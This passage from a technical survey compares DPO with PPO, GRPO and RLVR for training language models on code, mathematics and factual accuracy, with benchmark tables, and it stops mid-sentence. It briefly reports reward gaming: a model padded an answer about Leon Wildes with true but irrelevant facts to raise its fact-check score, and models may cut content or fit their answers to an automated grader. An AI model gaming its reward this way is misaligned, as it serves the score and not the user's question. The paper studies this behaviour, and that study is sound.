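The best-known evidence against DPO on code comes from *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, which trained Code Llama models of three sizes on APPS. PPO's reward came directly from the unit tests. For iterative DPO, the starting model wrote five programs per problem, and the same tests labelled each one correct or incorrect. The paper reports its APPS results as pass@5.

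| Model | Training | Introductory | Interview level | Competition level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | SFT | 30.0% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| | Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
| | PPO | 29.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| 13B | SFT | 33.7% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| | Iterative DPO | 33.0% | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| | PPO | 36.4% | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| 34B | SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| | Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| | PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

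Iterative DPO made models worse at every size and difficulty level. PPO clearly improved the two larger models but did slightly worse than SFT at 7B.

The source of the chosen programs may explain part of DPO's failure. When none of the five sampled programs was correct, the researchers used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer, whereas PPO trained only on the policy's own programs. On the test set, the 34B SFT model wrote a correct program within five attempts for only 10.1% of interview-level problems. If the training problems were about as hard for the model, most of the chosen programs for the harder problems came from the dataset, not the model.

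The gap was even larger on CodeContests, a harder set of problems. The 34B model wrote 1,000 programs per problem. A filter ran them on the example tests in the problem statement, and at most ten went on to the hidden tests. This measure is called 10@1k.

| Training | Validation problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 19.7% | 22.4% |

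The DPO run used the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs. After one pass through them, the model wrote many meaningless snippets and solved nothing. This shows that DPO can break a model completely, but the failed run is weak evidence of how a well-tuned one would perform.

In the paper's tuning experiments on CodeContests, PPO raised the share of problems solved in ten attempts from 0.9% to 6.8%, and in 1,000 attempts from 12.0% to 21.4%. The SFT model had failed on many of the newly solved problems even with 1,000 attempts, so PPO did more than make the model consistent.

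Because PPO's reward came from test results, these experiments compare DPO with RLVR. In the study by Ivison and colleagues, PPO with learned reward models also outperformed DPO on coding, but by much smaller margins.

### Why solutions make difficult preference pairs

In one GSM8K problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the model has to find the total. Suppose the chosen solution is "In May she sold 24. The total is 48 + 24 = 72", and the rejected one is identical except that it ends in 62. The label doesn't mark where the mistake is.

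*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) argues that DPO does little for long mathematical reasoning because rejecting a whole solution also penalises its correct steps. Most wrong solutions start correctly and go wrong in the middle. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) makes a similar point about labels on whole answers.

The argument depends on how the two solutions are worded. A solution's log probability is the sum of the log probabilities of its steps:

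$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log \pi_\theta(s_i \mid x, s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

If both solutions begin with exactly the same sentence, that sentence cancels out of the DPO loss, so DPO doesn't directly penalise it. But if only the rejected solution begins "Half of 48 is 24", nothing cancels, and DPO makes a correct sentence less probable. Pairs with identical beginnings, however, are prone to likelihood displacement because the answers are so similar.

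Coarse labels can't be the whole explanation, since RLVR has them too. GRPO gives every token in a solution the same credit, based on whether the final answer is right, but it keeps sampling new solutions from the current policy. If a correct step appears in both good and bad solutions, some updates raise its probability and others lower it, and much of this cancels over many samples. DPO on a fixed dataset has only its original pairs to average over.

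### Raising the probability of correct solutions

*Smaug* (Pal et al., 2024) introduced DPO-Positive, which addresses displacement by adding a penalty to the loss whenever the policy gives the chosen answer a lower probability than the reference model does.

Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, use a simpler addition, which rewards the policy for making the chosen solution more probable:

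$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

The second term is the SFT loss averaged over the solution's tokens, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Pang and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B Chat and sampled 30 solutions to each GSM8K problem. They paired solutions that had the right final answer with solutions that had a wrong one. After each round of training, the new model generated the solutions for the next round. They repeated the experiment on MATH and on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

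| Training | GSM8K | MATH | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 12.5% | 77.8% |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2% | 16.8% | 79.8% |
| Plain DPO | 61.8% | 12.4% | 82.8% |
| Plain DPO after that SFT | 60.3% | 10.5% | 83.5% |
| DPO with the extra term, first round | 73.1% | 17.7% | 84.8% |
| DPO with the extra term, last round | 81.6% | 20.8% | 86.7% |

Plain DPO did worse than simple imitation on both mathematics tests, even though every pair had a checked answer. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less probable under plain DPO and more probable with the extra term, which fits the displacement explanation. On MATH, DPO with the extra term beat imitation by 0.9 points after one round, a much smaller gain than on GSM8K. On ARC-Challenge, plain DPO beat imitation without the extra term.

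Some of the improvement came from new solutions. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round raised the GSM8K score from 73.1% to 74.8%, whereas a second round with new solutions raised it to 78.0%.

The extra term doesn't always help. Lanchantin and colleagues added it to DPO runs that regularly refreshed their training answers and saw no benefit. The chosen answers had not lost much probability in those runs, so the term had little to correct.

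### Comparing one step at a time

Step-DPO changes the pairs and keeps the DPO loss. Lai and colleagues build each pair as follows:

1. The model solves a problem step by step and gets the wrong answer.
2. GPT-4 or a person finds the first wrong step, which becomes the rejected answer.
3. The model continues several times from the correct steps before it, until some of the continuations reach the right final answer.
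4. The first step of one of those continuations becomes the chosen answer.

The correct steps are now part of the prompt, so training cannot penalise them. With 5,000 training pairs for each method, a 7B Qwen2 model scored 55.8% on MATH after Step-DPO and 55.0% after DPO, up from 54.8% before either. The 72B model scored 64.1% after Step-DPO and 62.5% after DPO, up from 61.7%. Sampling error on 5,000 problems is about 0.7 points per score, so the 7B result is weak evidence and the 72B result is somewhat stronger. Step-DPO also used more information than DPO, since someone had to find the errors.

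The 7B model scored higher when trained on chosen steps it had written itself (55.8%) than on steps GPT-4 had corrected (55.1%). Lai and colleagues explain that the model assigns a low probability to GPT-4's wording and has trouble learning to produce it.

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Step-DPO*, propose training on every step of a solution. They train a process reward model, which scores individual steps, and use it to give likely correct steps more weight in chosen solutions and likely wrong steps more weight in rejected ones. To avoid paying for step labels, they label every step in a training solution good or bad according to whether the final answer is right. They also re-test the other methods on MATH.

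| Starting model | Before | DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral 7B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 28.9% | 30.5% |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 32.6% | 23.4% | 31.8% | 35.0% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B after SFT | 51.7% | 51.7% | 52.9% | 53.2% |
| Qwen2 7B after SFT | 53.9% | 20.0% | 54.9% | 55.4% |

Both step-level methods avoided DPO's large drops in performance, but they improved on the starting models by a few points at most, and Step-DPO made one model slightly worse. Xu and colleagues have an interest in their own method doing well, so the small differences in its favour need independent confirmation.

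Xu and colleagues found that DPO cut Qwen2's score to 20.0%, but Lai and colleagues got 55.0% with DPO from the same released SFT model. The two teams used different preference pairs and apparently very different betas, 0.05 and 0.4 respectively. Those choices made a difference of 35 points, far more than any repair gained. A claim that DPO harms mathematics therefore means little without the data and settings used.

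### The same checker with different training methods

The claim that models learn less from the same information with DPO than with reinforcement learning is often confused with the claim that they learn less from preference labels than from checked answers. Testing the first claim requires giving both methods the same checker, while testing the second requires keeping the method fixed and changing the source of the labels.

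Lanchantin and colleagues ran the first kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with problems from NuminaMath, a large collection of competition mathematics. A checker marked each solution as right or wrong. GRPO used these marks as rewards, while DPO used them to pair a random correct solution with a random incorrect one. The scores are average accuracy over 50 solutions per problem.

| Training | MATH500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
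|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| DPO, new solutions every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| DPO, new solutions every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| DPO, new solutions every update | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

Offline DPO improved about half as much as GRPO. When DPO was given fresh solutions, even if only every 100 updates, it improved about as much as GRPO. Offline DPO's disadvantage in this experiment therefore came mostly from training on old answers rather than from the DPO loss.

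This seems to contradict the APPS results, where iterative DPO also had checked labels and fresh programs but still failed. But when the model could not solve a problem, the APPS experiment inserted a solution from the dataset, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues skipped any problem without both a correct and an incorrect solution. The APPS problems were also much harder for the model, and the two studies used different reinforcement learning algorithms. Nobody has separated the effects of these differences, but the NuminaMath results show that the DPO loss is not always worse for reasoning.

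### Preference labels and checked answers

The chat runs by Lanchantin and colleagues, which used a learned reward model, are relevant to the second claim. Online DPO on chat prompts lowered the MATH500 score from 47.4% to 35.0%, while online DPO on mathematics problems with checked answers raised it to 58.7%. Further training of the mathematics-trained model on chat prompts lowered its score to 33.3%.

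The loss was the same throughout, so choosing DPO over reinforcement learning doesn't explain these swings. But the prompts changed along with the labels, so it isn't clear how much of the damage came from the reward model. Training on both kinds of prompt at once, each with its own reward, kept the MATH500 score at 57.3% and also improved the chat scores.

*G3PO* (2026) gives a more direct comparison on mathematics between GRPO with checked answers, a related algorithm called GOPO with a learned reward model, and a hybrid of the two. GRPO was slightly better than GOPO on easier tests such as GSM8K and MATH500. On harder tests, including three years of AIME problems, the two were close and GOPO was sometimes slightly ahead. The hybrid beat both on every test.

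Training on checked answers therefore doesn't always beat training on preferences by much, at least when the reward model is good at judging mathematics. A reward model trained on general chat may be far worse at it. *G3PO* also compares only two forms of reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how DPO would have performed with either kind of label.

### What DPO adds before RLVR

Ettinger and colleagues found that the 7B Olmo 3 reasoning model had a higher average score with both DPO and RLVR than with either alone. The mathematics and code scores from the same runs, in which RLVR stopped after 1,000 steps, look different.

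| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HumanEvalPlus (code) | LiveCodeBench (code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.6 | 57.6 | 88.2 | 67.8 |
| SFT and DPO | 74.6 | 62.7 | 91.4 | 75.1 |
| SFT and RLVR | 70.0 | 62.4 | 87.9 | 70.7 |
| SFT, DPO and RLVR | 73.2 | 64.2 | 89.9 | 73.4 |

DPO alone scored highest on three of the four tests. Adding RLVR afterwards raised AIME 2025 by 1.5 points and lowered the other three by a similar amount. The overall average rose mostly because of gains in other abilities, especially following precise instructions, which improved by 6.4 points. These are single runs, and each AIME has only 30 problems, so differences of one or two points mean very little. DPO's seven-point gain on LiveCodeBench is less likely to be noise.

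RLVR can add much more in other cases. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that it helped the previous generation at each model size tested. RLVR also more than doubled the AIME 2025 score of the 32B Olmo 3 Instruct model. The 7B reasoning model had already learned long reasoning from SFT, so a short RLVR run probably had less to add.

Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs contrast a strong model's answers with a weak one's. Nobody had checked whether the chosen answers were correct, but DPO on these pairs raised a development model's LiveCodeBench score from 67.0 to 72.6. Unchecked preferences can therefore improve reasoning substantially when the gap in quality is wide. The 32B model that wrote the chosen answers scored 89.6 on the same test, so the method may work less well for developers without a model stronger than the one they are training.

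The DPO model also solved more AIME problems than the SFT model when both had up to 32 attempts per problem. DPO therefore did more than make the model repeat its usual answers more reliably. Ettinger and colleagues think this makes the DPO model a better starting point for RLVR, which in some conditions mainly teaches a model to solve on the first attempt what it could already solve in several. In their experiments, RLVR runs that started from the SFT model sometimes caught up with those that started from the DPO model, but never clearly did better.

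## Testing for false statements

A program can run code against test cases, but no equally simple check exists for a biography or a medical explanation. Researchers break such answers into small statements and check each one against sources, so the score depends on the checker, the sources and the length of the answer.

Some experiments in this section compare DPO models trained on different preference pairs, and others compare DPO with reinforcement learning whose reward includes a fact checker. None compares DPO with standard reward-model RLHF on the same pairs. Ivison and colleagues and Janiak and colleagues provide better-matched comparisons. Their DPO models mostly scored higher than their PPO models on TruthfulQA and on judged factuality, though longer answers may explain the difference in judged factuality.

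### Counting true and false statements

Many studies of long answers use FActScore, a method from 2023:

1. A language model splits the answer into statements that each contain one fact. "Yo-Yo Ma, born in 1951 in Paris" becomes one statement about the year, which is wrong, and one about the place, which is right.
2. A second model decides whether Wikipedia supports each statement.
3. The score is the share of statements that Wikipedia supports, also called factual precision.

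VeriScore, a later method, extracts only statements that someone could verify and checks them with web searches.

Suppose a user asks two models about Mara Ellwood, a fictional botanist. The first model says she was a Welsh botanist, born in 1904, who studied mosses. Only the birth year is wrong. The second gives the same answer and adds six details. It correctly says that she taught in Cardiff, wrote two field guides and died in 1971, but wrongly says that she explored Norway, won a medal and died in Oslo.

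| Invented example | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| True statements | 3 | 6 |
| False statements | 1 | 4 |
| Factual precision | 75% | 60% |

The long answer contains twice as many true statements as the short one, but four times as many false ones. The short answer therefore scores higher on precision but lower on the number of true statements, so a fair test has to report how many statements are true and how many are false.

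Automatic checking is much cheaper than human checking, which takes a professional about nine minutes per biography, but it can exaggerate an improvement. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used FActScore to train a model and then asked people to check its answers. The gain in accuracy on biographies was 26 points by human checking and 25 by FActScore, but on medical questions it was 18 points by human checking and 27 by FActScore.

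An answer to a short factual question is correct, wrong or an abstention such as "I don't know". *InFact* (Cohen, Biswas and de Melo, 2025) defines precision as the share of attempted answers that are correct, and recall as the share of all questions that the model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is usually the share of all questions that the model answers wrongly.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets half of them right. After training, it abstains on 40 of them, including 5 that it used to get right. Its precision rises from 50% to 75% and its hallucination rate falls from 50% to 15%, although it has learned no new facts. Its recall falls from 50% to 45%.

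### DPO on answers ranked by factuality

Tian and colleagues were among the first to use DPO to reduce false statements, and their preference labels reflected only factuality. They had the model write ten short biographies of each person in the training set, scored them with FActScore and made a preference pair from every two biographies with different scores. They did the same with six answers to each medical question.

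Another version used labels that need no outside source. GPT-3.5 turned each statement into a question, and a language model answered it 20 times. The statement's score was the share of those answers that matched the most common one, since a model's answers tend to be more consistent when they are correct.

The table shows the average number of statements per answer for Llama 2 7B.

| Model | True, biographies | False, biographies | True, medical | False, medical |
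|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Llama 2 Chat, trained with RLHF | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by FActScore | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO, pairs ranked by consistency | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Compared with SFT, DPO with FActScore labels cut false statements by 61% on biographies and 49% on medical questions, and the answers contained more true statements. The DPO models also made far fewer errors than Llama 2 Chat, but this doesn't show that DPO is better than RLHF. Meta trained Llama 2 Chat on general chat preferences, while the DPO models learned from factuality labels on the same two tasks as the test.

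DPO can also be applied after RLHF. When Tian and colleagues applied factuality DPO to Llama 2 Chat, which had already been trained with RLHF, false statements per biography fell from 6.4 to 4.1 and true ones rose slightly. The change was negligible on medical questions.

GPT-4 rated the factuality-tuned Llama 2 model as less conversational than the SFT model in about two-thirds of 32 comparisons. DPO had made the model more accurate and a little less conversational, which is the opposite of the claimed trade-off.

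### Better answers can train a worse model

In a pilot study with Llama 2 7B, reported in *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found that biographies the model wrote with retrieved documents in its prompt made worse training data than biographies it wrote alone, even though the documents should make the biographies more factual. They trained on biographies of 500 people and tested on 183.

| Model | FActScore | True statements | False statements |
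|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO with document-based biographies as chosen answers | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

The document-based biographies were much more accurate than the model's own. But when Lin and colleagues used them as the chosen answers and the model's own as the rejected ones, the trained model made 34.9 false statements per biography, up from 22.0 for the base model. Both DPO runs used the same loss, so the difference between their results came from the data.

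Lin and colleagues propose that this happened because the chosen answers contained facts the model didn't know. Training on biographies of 500 people can teach a model to write as if it had looked up the details, without teaching it much about 183 others. The trained model made about 48 statements per biography, compared with 36 for the base model, and fewer of them were true.

In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They scored answers with FActScore and with ANAH-v2, the checker that had also labelled their training pairs.

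| Source of the pairs | ANAH-v2 | FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| The model itself | 77.5% | 25.6% |
| A different model | 59.4% | 21.3% |
| The model itself, with documents for the chosen answers only | 39.4% | 16.2% |

Pairs from a different model also helped, though less than the model's own, which suggests that unfamiliar facts are only part of the problem. In the harmful pairs, only the chosen answer was based on documents, so DPO may have taught the model to imitate whatever distinguished document-based writing from ordinary writing, including its level of detail. Olmo 3's preference pairs also came mostly from other models, but they didn't match a document-based answer against one written without documents, and Olmo 3's PopQA score rose after DPO.

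Gu and colleagues also changed the loss. A mostly accurate answer can still contain false sentences, and ordinary DPO makes these more probable along with the rest. Their method, Mask-DPO, ignores false sentences in the chosen answer and true sentences in the rejected one. With pairs made from the model's own answers, the change raised the ANAH-v2 score from 68.4% to 77.5% and FActScore from 23.4% to 25.6%. Switching from the document-based pairs to the model's own, with the loss unchanged, made a difference of 38 points on ANAH-v2 and 9 on FActScore, about four times the effect of changing the loss.

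Reward-model RLHF might have the same problem. A reward model trained on the document-based pairs could learn to favour specific dates and names. If it couldn't distinguish real ones from invented ones, the policy could raise its score by inventing more. These studies didn't test this.

### What ordinary preference labels teach

Most preference datasets are based on general helpfulness rather than factuality. For their main experiment, Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B on general instructions. In the ordinary version, the SFT model judged how well its own answers followed the instructions, and the researchers used these judgments for DPO training.

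FLAME, the factuality-aware version, replaced human answers to factual prompts with the model's own during SFT. During DPO, it added pairs ranked by a fact checker and left out any pair whose answers differed too much in how well they followed the instruction.

In the table, the win rate compares each model with ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval. The last two columns cover that benchmark's factual prompts.

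| Training | Win rate | True, biographies | False, biographies | True, factual prompts | False, factual prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 27.1% | 21.1 | 26.8 | 16.7 | 29.0 |
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 24.6 | 35.0 | 22.9 | 34.6 |
| DPO on factuality pairs only | 40.8% | 19.8 | 23.9 | 17.5 | 19.0 |
| FLAME | 51.2% | 25.9 | 28.5 | 24.1 | 25.5 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B, trained with RLHF | 66.2% | 23.4 | 43.6 | 22.3 | 36.4 |

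Like the long answer in the invented example, ordinary DPO added both true and false statements. The average biography gained 3.5 true statements and 8.2 false ones, and the judge rated the results far above the SFT model's answers. FLAME kept the extra true statements and removed most of the extra false ones. Its FActScore on biographies was 47.9, compared with 42.3 for ordinary DPO.

Much of that improvement came from SFT. With the new SFT data and ordinary DPO, the model made only 28.7 false statements per biography, almost as few as with the full method. On the factual prompts, the factuality pairs contributed more. Researchers should therefore check what the model learned during SFT before blaming DPO for false statements.

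Llama 2 Chat made the most false statements in both tests, so reward-model RLHF can also produce detailed, popular answers that are inaccurate. However, Meta used different data, so this is a poor test of the method. Scores from different studies are also hard to compare. Lin and colleagues gave this 70B model a FActScore of 33.2 on biographies, while Tian and colleagues gave the 7B version 74.8. Tian and colleagues asked for short biographies of well-known people, whereas the test Lin and colleagues used includes obscure people.

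Newer models show a similar effect. Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on a general preference dataset, to which they had added answers with deliberate errors. Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven. The researchers counted an answer as a hallucination if GPT-4o-mini scored it below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

Their method, F-DPO, labels every answer as factual or hallucinated and uses the labels twice. First, it swaps the two answers in any pair where the chosen one is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual. Then it changes the loss for pairs with a factual chosen answer and a hallucinated rejected one:

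$$-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)-\beta\lambda\big)$$

They set $\lambda$ to 100, so such a pair keeps more than half its maximum weight until the log probability gap between the answers has grown by 100. In ordinary DPO, the weight falls below half as soon as the gap starts to grow.

| Hallucination rate | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
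| Before training | 7.2% | 42.4% | 18.2% | 25.8% | 7.2% |
| Ordinary DPO | 8.0% | 30.2% | 23.8% | 29.0% | 9.2% |
| Ordinary DPO with swapped pairs | 3.6% | 28.0% | 17.6% | 26.0% | 6.4% |
| New loss without swapped pairs | 3.2% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 23.4% | 8.8% |
| Full F-DPO | 0.8% | 8.4% | 8.2% | 15.4% | 6.8% |

Correcting the preference pairs reduced hallucinations in all five models without changing the loss. The new loss alone reduced them more in four of the five, so this study doesn't support a general rule that data matters more than the loss. But the new loss also uses the factuality labels, which ordinary DPO doesn't have.

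All seven models hallucinated less often after F-DPO than after ordinary DPO, though one of the two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B, still hallucinated slightly more often than before training (11.6% against 9.8%). Chaduvula and colleagues had balanced the dataset across the combinations of factual and hallucinated answers, so it probably contained more pairs in the wrong order than an ordinary dataset would. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training answers and judged the results. Its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample (0.8), but the models could still have learned to give answers that suit GPT-4o-mini.

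### DPO against reinforcement learning with a fact checker

*InFact* contains the most direct comparison of DPO and PPO on facts, using Llama 3.2 1B. Cohen and colleagues chose questions that have several correct answers at different levels of detail. For example, Barack Obama was born in the United States, in Honolulu and in a particular hospital there. The most informative correct answer gets a reward of 1, less informative correct answers get less, "I don't know" gets 0 and a wrong answer gets -1. They trained one model with PPO directly on this reward and another with DPO on pairs of answers ranked by it. The reward is based on known answers, so the PPO run is a form of RLVR.

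The table shows the results on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.1% | 51.9% | 0% |
| DPO | 40.6% | 23.0% | 36.4% |
| PPO | 43.0% | 26.9% | 30.1% |

Both methods roughly halved the number of wrong answers, mostly by teaching the model to abstain. PPO abstained less often than DPO, so it gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. On the other four factual benchmarks, PPO's recall was also slightly higher than DPO's, and its precision was lower on three of them. Cohen and colleagues considered the differences too small to be statistically significant. The largest gap was on GRANOLA QA, a test of answers at different levels of detail, where DPO's accuracy was 56.7% and PPO's was 52.1%.

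For long answers, the comparisons use GRPO rather than PPO. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to reason before giving a factual answer. If $F$ of an answer's $T$ statements pass the fact check, the reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu J$$

The first term is roughly the answer's precision, and the second rewards detail. $J$ is 1 if a language model judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. $\lambda$ weights the detail term and $\mu$ weights $J$. The main GRPO model was trained with $\lambda = 0$, so its reward came only from the fact check and the judge.

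For DPO, the researchers sampled ten answers per prompt and paired two that differed greatly in precision but were nearly equal in length. The scores below are averages over six benchmarks. The win rate is against the original model, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Training | Precision | True statements | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
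| SFT, then GRPO with the fact check only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| SFT, then GRPO with the fact check and judge | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| SFT, then GRPO with all three terms | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |

GRPO raised precision by 23.1 points, the study's headline result, but DPO raised it by almost as much, 22.8 points. GRPO had a clearer advantage in helpfulness, where its win rate was 16.6 points higher than DPO's. Most of that advantage came from the judge, since GRPO with only the fact check had a win rate of 43.5%. This version is the fairer comparison, because the DPO pairs contained no information about helpfulness. It still beat DPO on all three measures, by 1.9 points of precision, 4.3 true statements and 5.7 points of win rate.

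Training on fresh answers may explain the remaining gap, as it did in the mathematics experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues. The DPO pairs were fixed and seem to have come from the original model rather than the SFT model.

A model can also exploit a reward that relies on a fact checker. In an early run, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" correctly called him an immigration attorney, then listed many true facts about immigration law. Such answers have high precision and plenty of detail but hardly address the question, so the researchers added the judge.

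Reinforcement learning for mathematics and code does not automatically make a model more truthful either. On the same six benchmarks, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without long reasoning. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues suspect that R1's training concentrated on logical tasks and neglected facts.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. A verifier compares the whole answer with retrieved web pages, and the reward is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 if it finds any. If each statement had an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 20 statements would be free of errors 36% of the time, and one with 40 statements only 13%. The reward therefore encourages the model to leave out doubtful statements, while the KL penalty discourages unnecessary changes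 to its answers.

With Qwen3 8B, reinforcement learning with a binary reward reduced the share of false statements in long answers from 76.2% to 45.8%. Reinforcement learning with VeriScore as the reward reduced it to 51.7%, and DPO on pairs ranked by VeriScore reduced it to 66.9%. The last two methods used similar factuality scores, so comparing them gives better evidence that online training can beat offline DPO than the binary reward's result does. But the VeriScore reward also lowered the AlpacaEval score by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the binary reward.

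The binary reward also trained the model to abstain on short questions, which reduced wrong answers from 60.6% to 27.6%. When told to guess anyway, the model was about as accurate as before. Training had evidently preserved its knowledge and made it better at abstaining when its answer was likely to be wrong.

A later study, *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026), found much smaller benefits from both rewards. It tested them with four models on five benchmarks, using a score that combines precision with the number of supported statements.

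| Model | Before | RL with VeriScore | RL with the binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3 14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

Only the Llama model improved much. The different score probably doesn't fully explain this, because removing false statements while keeping the true ones should have raised it. The prompts and training settings may also have differed, and Luo and colleagues were using these methods as baselines for their own. Still, Qwen3 8B is the model on which the binary reward originally did so well, so it is not yet well established that online reinforcement learning has a large advantage over DPO.

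### Does precision rise because the model says less?

A model can raise its precision by leaving out all difficult material, and critics of offline factuality tuning suspect it works this way. We can check this by counting true and false statements. Each row below compares a DPO model with the same model before DPO.

| Experiment | True statements | False statements |
|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues, biographies | 12.2 to 17.1 | 5.2 to 2.0 |
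| Tian and colleagues, medical questions | 11.8 to 12.5 | 6.8 to 3.5 |
| Lin and colleagues, factuality pairs only, biographies | 21.1 to 19.8 | 26.8 to 23.9 |
| Lin and colleagues, factuality pairs only, factual prompts | 16.7 to 17.5 | 29.0 to 19.0 |
| Gu and colleagues, Mask-DPO, biographies | 16.8 to 12.2 | 31.6 to 15.2 |

The objection holds for only some of the experiments. Mask-DPO lost more than a quarter of the true statements in its biographies, a task it had not trained on. But it cut false statements disproportionately, dropping 3.5 for every true one it lost, whereas before training it made about 1.9 for every true one. In three of the other four rows, the number of true statements rose. DPO in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* also increased true statements, from 23.5 to 25.7, but the judge found the answers less helpful.

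Reinforcement learning can lead to the same problem. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, trained DPO and GRPO from the same 14B SFT model with the same two reward signals. One was FActScore alone. The other, KLC, combined three parts:

- a checklist of facts that the base model could state and that Wikipedia supports, which rewards covering them
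- a penalty for contradicting the checklist
- a learned model that estimates whether each statement is true.

That learned model makes the KLC runs more like reward-model RLHF than the others in this section, although the researchers trained it on individually checked statements rather than preference pairs.

On the LongWiki benchmark, recall measures how many supported statements an answer contains relative to a target of 32. The win rates come from LongFact, another set of prompts that ask for long factual answers.

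| Training | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | LongFact win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 53.2% | 50.3% | |
| DPO with FActScore | 53.8% | 50.2% | 47.2% |
| GRPO with FActScore | 64.7% | 47.2% | 29.6% |
| DPO with KLC | 58.4% | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| GRPO with KLC | 59.7% | 66.3% | 79.3% |

With FActScore as the reward, GRPO gained far more precision than DPO, but its answers contained fewer supported statements and the judge rated them much lower. With KLC, GRPO was only slightly more precise than DPO but covered many more facts. GRPO responded more strongly than DPO to both rewards, including the flaw in FActScore. That flaw can become serious. In a separate run from the base model, with the truthfulness estimate as the only factual reward, LongWiki precision rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, but recall fell from 66.1% to 36.9%.

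GRPO's stronger response could come from training on newly sampled answers, from moving further from the reference model, or from a real advantage over the DPO loss. Running online DPO with the same fact checker, and comparing it with GRPO at the same KL divergence, would help separate these explanations.

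## Testing variety and fluency

The claimed trade-off is that DPO makes up for lost accuracy with more fluent or more varied text. Fluency and variety are different qualities. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks Llama 3.3 70B Instruct which online shop to try first for a leather wallet. The model answers "Amazon" in all four samples, so its answers are fluent but not varied.

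### Measuring variety

Lexical diversity is variety in wording. The simplest measure is the number of different $n$-word sequences (n-grams) in a set of answers divided by the total number of n-grams. Longer texts repeat more phrases by chance, so many researchers use expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD), which divides the number of different n-grams by the number expected in random text of the same length.

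Semantic diversity is variety in meaning. To measure it, researchers usually represent each answer by its embedding, a list of numbers produced by a model such as Sentence-BERT, and average the cosine distance between every pair of answers. The distance is 0 for answers with the same embedding and about 1 for unrelated ones.

The Vendi score uses the same similarities to estimate how many really different answers a set contains. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix divided by the number of answers, the score is

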